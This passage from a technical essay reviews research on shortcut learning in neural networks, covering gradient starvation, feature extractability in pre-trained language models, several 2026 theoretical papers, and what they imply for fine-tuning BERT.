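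Nakkiran and colleagues describe this as the network retaining the linear classifier, but a network can do so without retaining the classifier's mistakes. In the two-weight model, predictions after step 250 are right wherever the shortcut was right, so retention is complete by this measure, even though the model no longer follows the shortcut on counterexamples. Their result supports the claim that networks learn simple functions first, but it can't show whether a heuristic lasts.

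### Gradient starvation

A feature that a model learns early can slow the learning of others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, after finding that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. In the two-weight model, the intended weight grows by 0.1 in the first step, but by only about 0.04 per step after ten steps and 0.03 after thirty. Its growth slows even though the intended feature is as useful as before, because the shortcut has already reduced the loss on the consistent examples, which then contribute little to any weight's updates.

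*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the trained model's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of different strength. The proof assumes two labels, a small penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that it behaves like a linear function of its weights.

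In its simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units has to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. When the groups are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone separates them, the network ignores the vertical one. Training longer didn't change this, nor did several standard kinds of regularization or switching to the Adam optimizer.

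The shift removes all the counterexamples to the horizontal rule, so this case matches the two-weight model without counterexamples. When a dataset does contain counterexamples, they keep a large influence on the weights until the model gets them right, so starvation can delay learning without preventing it.

The paper's remedy is spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the model from reducing the loss indefinitely by becoming more confident in the strong feature. It would not help the two-weight model without counterexamples, because every step would still change the weights in the ratio 5 to 1.

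### Features that pre-training has made easy to extract

Before fine-tuning, a pre-trained language model already represents much of the structure of language, and small classifiers can recover grammatical structure from it with high accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning, the model often behaves as if it used only surface features. Lovering and colleagues ran experiments to investigate this discrepancy and attributed it to competition from features that are easier to extract.

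In the two-weight model, better pre-training corresponds to a larger intended feature. If that feature had size 1 like the shortcut, the first step would give it an effect of 0.5 against the shortcut's 0.4, and the model would classify counterexamples correctly from that step on. Any size above about 0.9 is enough. The early heuristic stage is therefore not inevitable, and a model that never shows one may have started with a more accessible version of the intended feature. To test whether ease of extraction is the cause, Lovering and colleagues suggest changing how easy the feature is to extract before fine-tuning, for example by first training the model to parse sentences.

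*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the comparison from labelled examples to training GPT-2 on rewards, and found that reinforcement learning also favoured the more extractable feature. It measured extractability by description length, as Lovering and colleagues had. In its sentiment tasks, the ratio of the spurious feature's description length to the target feature's ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. At 0.19, the spurious feature took 171 units to describe and the target 907, so the spurious feature was much easier to extract. At 5.64, the target was easier to extract.

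Masked-word prediction, the task on which BERT was pre-trained, may make intended features easier to learn. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) proves, in a simplified setting, that learning from a feature supplied by this kind of pre-training is at least as easy as learning from the spurious feature. It only conjectures that a model will then rely less on the spurious feature, and acknowledges that a proof would require knowing more about the model.

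Fine-tuning can also make shortcut features easier to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) trained linear classifiers to detect negation words and word overlap from the internal representations of inference models. These features became easier to extract after the models were trained with methods designed to reduce reliance on them. The two-weight model likewise keeps a shortcut weight of 1.10 after it stops following the shortcut.

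### Proofs and models from 2026

Three papers from 2026 study shortcuts in less simplified settings, and they reach different conclusions about whether the intended feature eventually wins.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network whose inputs are $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match (the XOR function), so neither number predicts it alone. The shortcut is the third number, which equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of examples. Each training step uses new examples, so the network can't memorise any.

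Early in training, the shortcut and the XOR feature grow at similar multiplicative rates, but the shortcut gets a head start of a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Once the shortcut is strong, it suppresses the XOR feature's growth. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, accuracy approaches 100% on consistent examples and 0% on counterexamples as $d$ grows, even after as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. The theorem covers only that length of training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

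For a fixed $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a calculation for a single simplified neuron. In their simulations with $d=100$, some neurons picked up the XOR feature around step 500 when counterexamples were common enough. The network then split into separate groups of neurons for the two features, and it never fully lost the shortcut. In the simplified calculation, the XOR feature catches up at time

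$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/u_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $u_0$ is its initial strength and $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. With $u_0 = 0.001$, reducing the share of counterexamples from 10% to 1% makes this take about 4.6 times as long, and reducing it to 0.1% makes it take about 31 times as long. As in the two-weight model, the intended feature wins eventually but may need far more training than anyone would do.

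Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, are less optimistic. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the model's output on another:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

In an extremely wide network, this kernel stays nearly constant during training. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across examples that the model learns independently. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ above) is the pattern's eigenvalue. The model therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. In the two-weight model, the eigenvalues are about 1.03 and 0.014. The larger one belongs almost entirely to the shortcut, so the model learns the shortcut about 70 times as fast as the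 other pattern.

Lim and colleagues proved that shortcuts have large eigenvalues in a linear network when most of the data lies in clusters that share the shortcut. They also calculated how much influence each cluster's feature keeps after training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the size of the weight for cluster $k$ is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

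where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance within it. Without variance, and with centres at distance 1, every cluster gets a weight of 1 regardless of its share. With a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. More training can't change this, because these are already the best weights for the training distribution. Spectral decoupling doesn't remove the imbalance either. With a strong penalty, the boundary approaches the one that squared-error training gives.

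However, features that are learned faster don't always have more influence on the final model. Lim and colleagues note that a more distant cluster centre raises a feature's eigenvalue but can lower its final weight. Their evidence from larger networks is less direct. They found that a pre-trained image classifier's kernel aligned better with "shortcut labels" than with the true labels, but they had chosen those shortcut labels from the network's predictions.

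Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that the outcome depends on batch size. They model each training example as a player in a game with two strategies, in which its gradient mainly trains either the part of the network that detects the intended feature or the part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the reduction in the example's loss, which depends on the other examples' strategies because all the examples change the same network. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

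In this model, all examples end up with the shortcut strategy if every step uses the whole training set, but with the intended one if each step uses a small random batch. This is because a few examples that favour the intended feature can land in the same batch by chance, where their strategy does well enough to spread. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time, test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. The difference is small, and the test data had the same colour pattern as the training data, so this is weak evidence about reliance on colour.

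The theorems also assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, that each example has exactly one of each, and that the angles between the strategies and the weight updates stay constant. The two-weight model trains on the whole dataset at every step and still ends up with the intended feature, so the full-batch result isn't a general law. Li and colleagues warn that a network may be unable to recover after learning too much of the shortcut, and that noise in the data can keep the shortcut dominant even with small batches.

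Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper holds fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar limit the number of steps, and the intended feature can still catch up later if counterexamples are common enough. Lim and colleagues look at the end of training, where variance within the clusters keeps the shortcut useful. The dispute with Li and colleagues is harder to resolve because their result depends on assumptions about the network that the other two papers don't make. The distinction between full and small batches matters less for fine-tuning than the others, since nearly everyone uses small batches.

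### From small models to a transformer

The argument about the first steps carries over best to pre-trained transformers. For a small enough step, the kernel describes how training on one example affects another in any network with smooth outputs. Researchers could calculate this kernel for BERT before fine-tuning and use it to predict whether the first steps on MNLI will push HANS counterexamples towards the wrong answer. That would test the theory on BERT without assuming that the model is linear or very wide.

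The limit of long training is a much less reliable guide. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports that deep linear networks have the same largest-margin limit with exponential loss. According to *Position* (2026), other researchers have extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. These researchers saw margins continue to grow in image classifiers that already fitted their training data. Transformers usually contain components that break this scaling rule. In any case, a model approaches the limit at a rate of $1/\log t$, so a few epochs of fine-tuning with a learning rate that falls to zero would end far from it.

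The optimizer affects both the start of training and the limit it approaches. BERT's usual optimizer is a version of Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes the limit. In the two-weight model, Adam's first step would change both weights by the same amount, so the shortcut's effect would be five times as large as the intended feature's instead of 20 times. The shortcut would still come first, but with a much smaller lead. In a transformer, each feature is spread over many weights, so Adam could reduce the lead by more or less than this.

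The biggest difference is that LaBonte and Muthukumar's network has to learn XOR from random weights, while BERT starts fine-tuning already able to represent who did what to whom and mainly has to learn to use that information. Their estimates of training time are therefore a poor guide to how many epochs BERT needs. The two-weight model suggests a more useful experiment, which would follow a pre-trained model through long runs while separately varying the number of counterexamples, their share of the data and how easy the intended feature is to extract. If memorisation is the obstacle, adding varied counterexamples should help even when their share stays the same. If the model is only learning slowly, more epochs on the original data should be enough.
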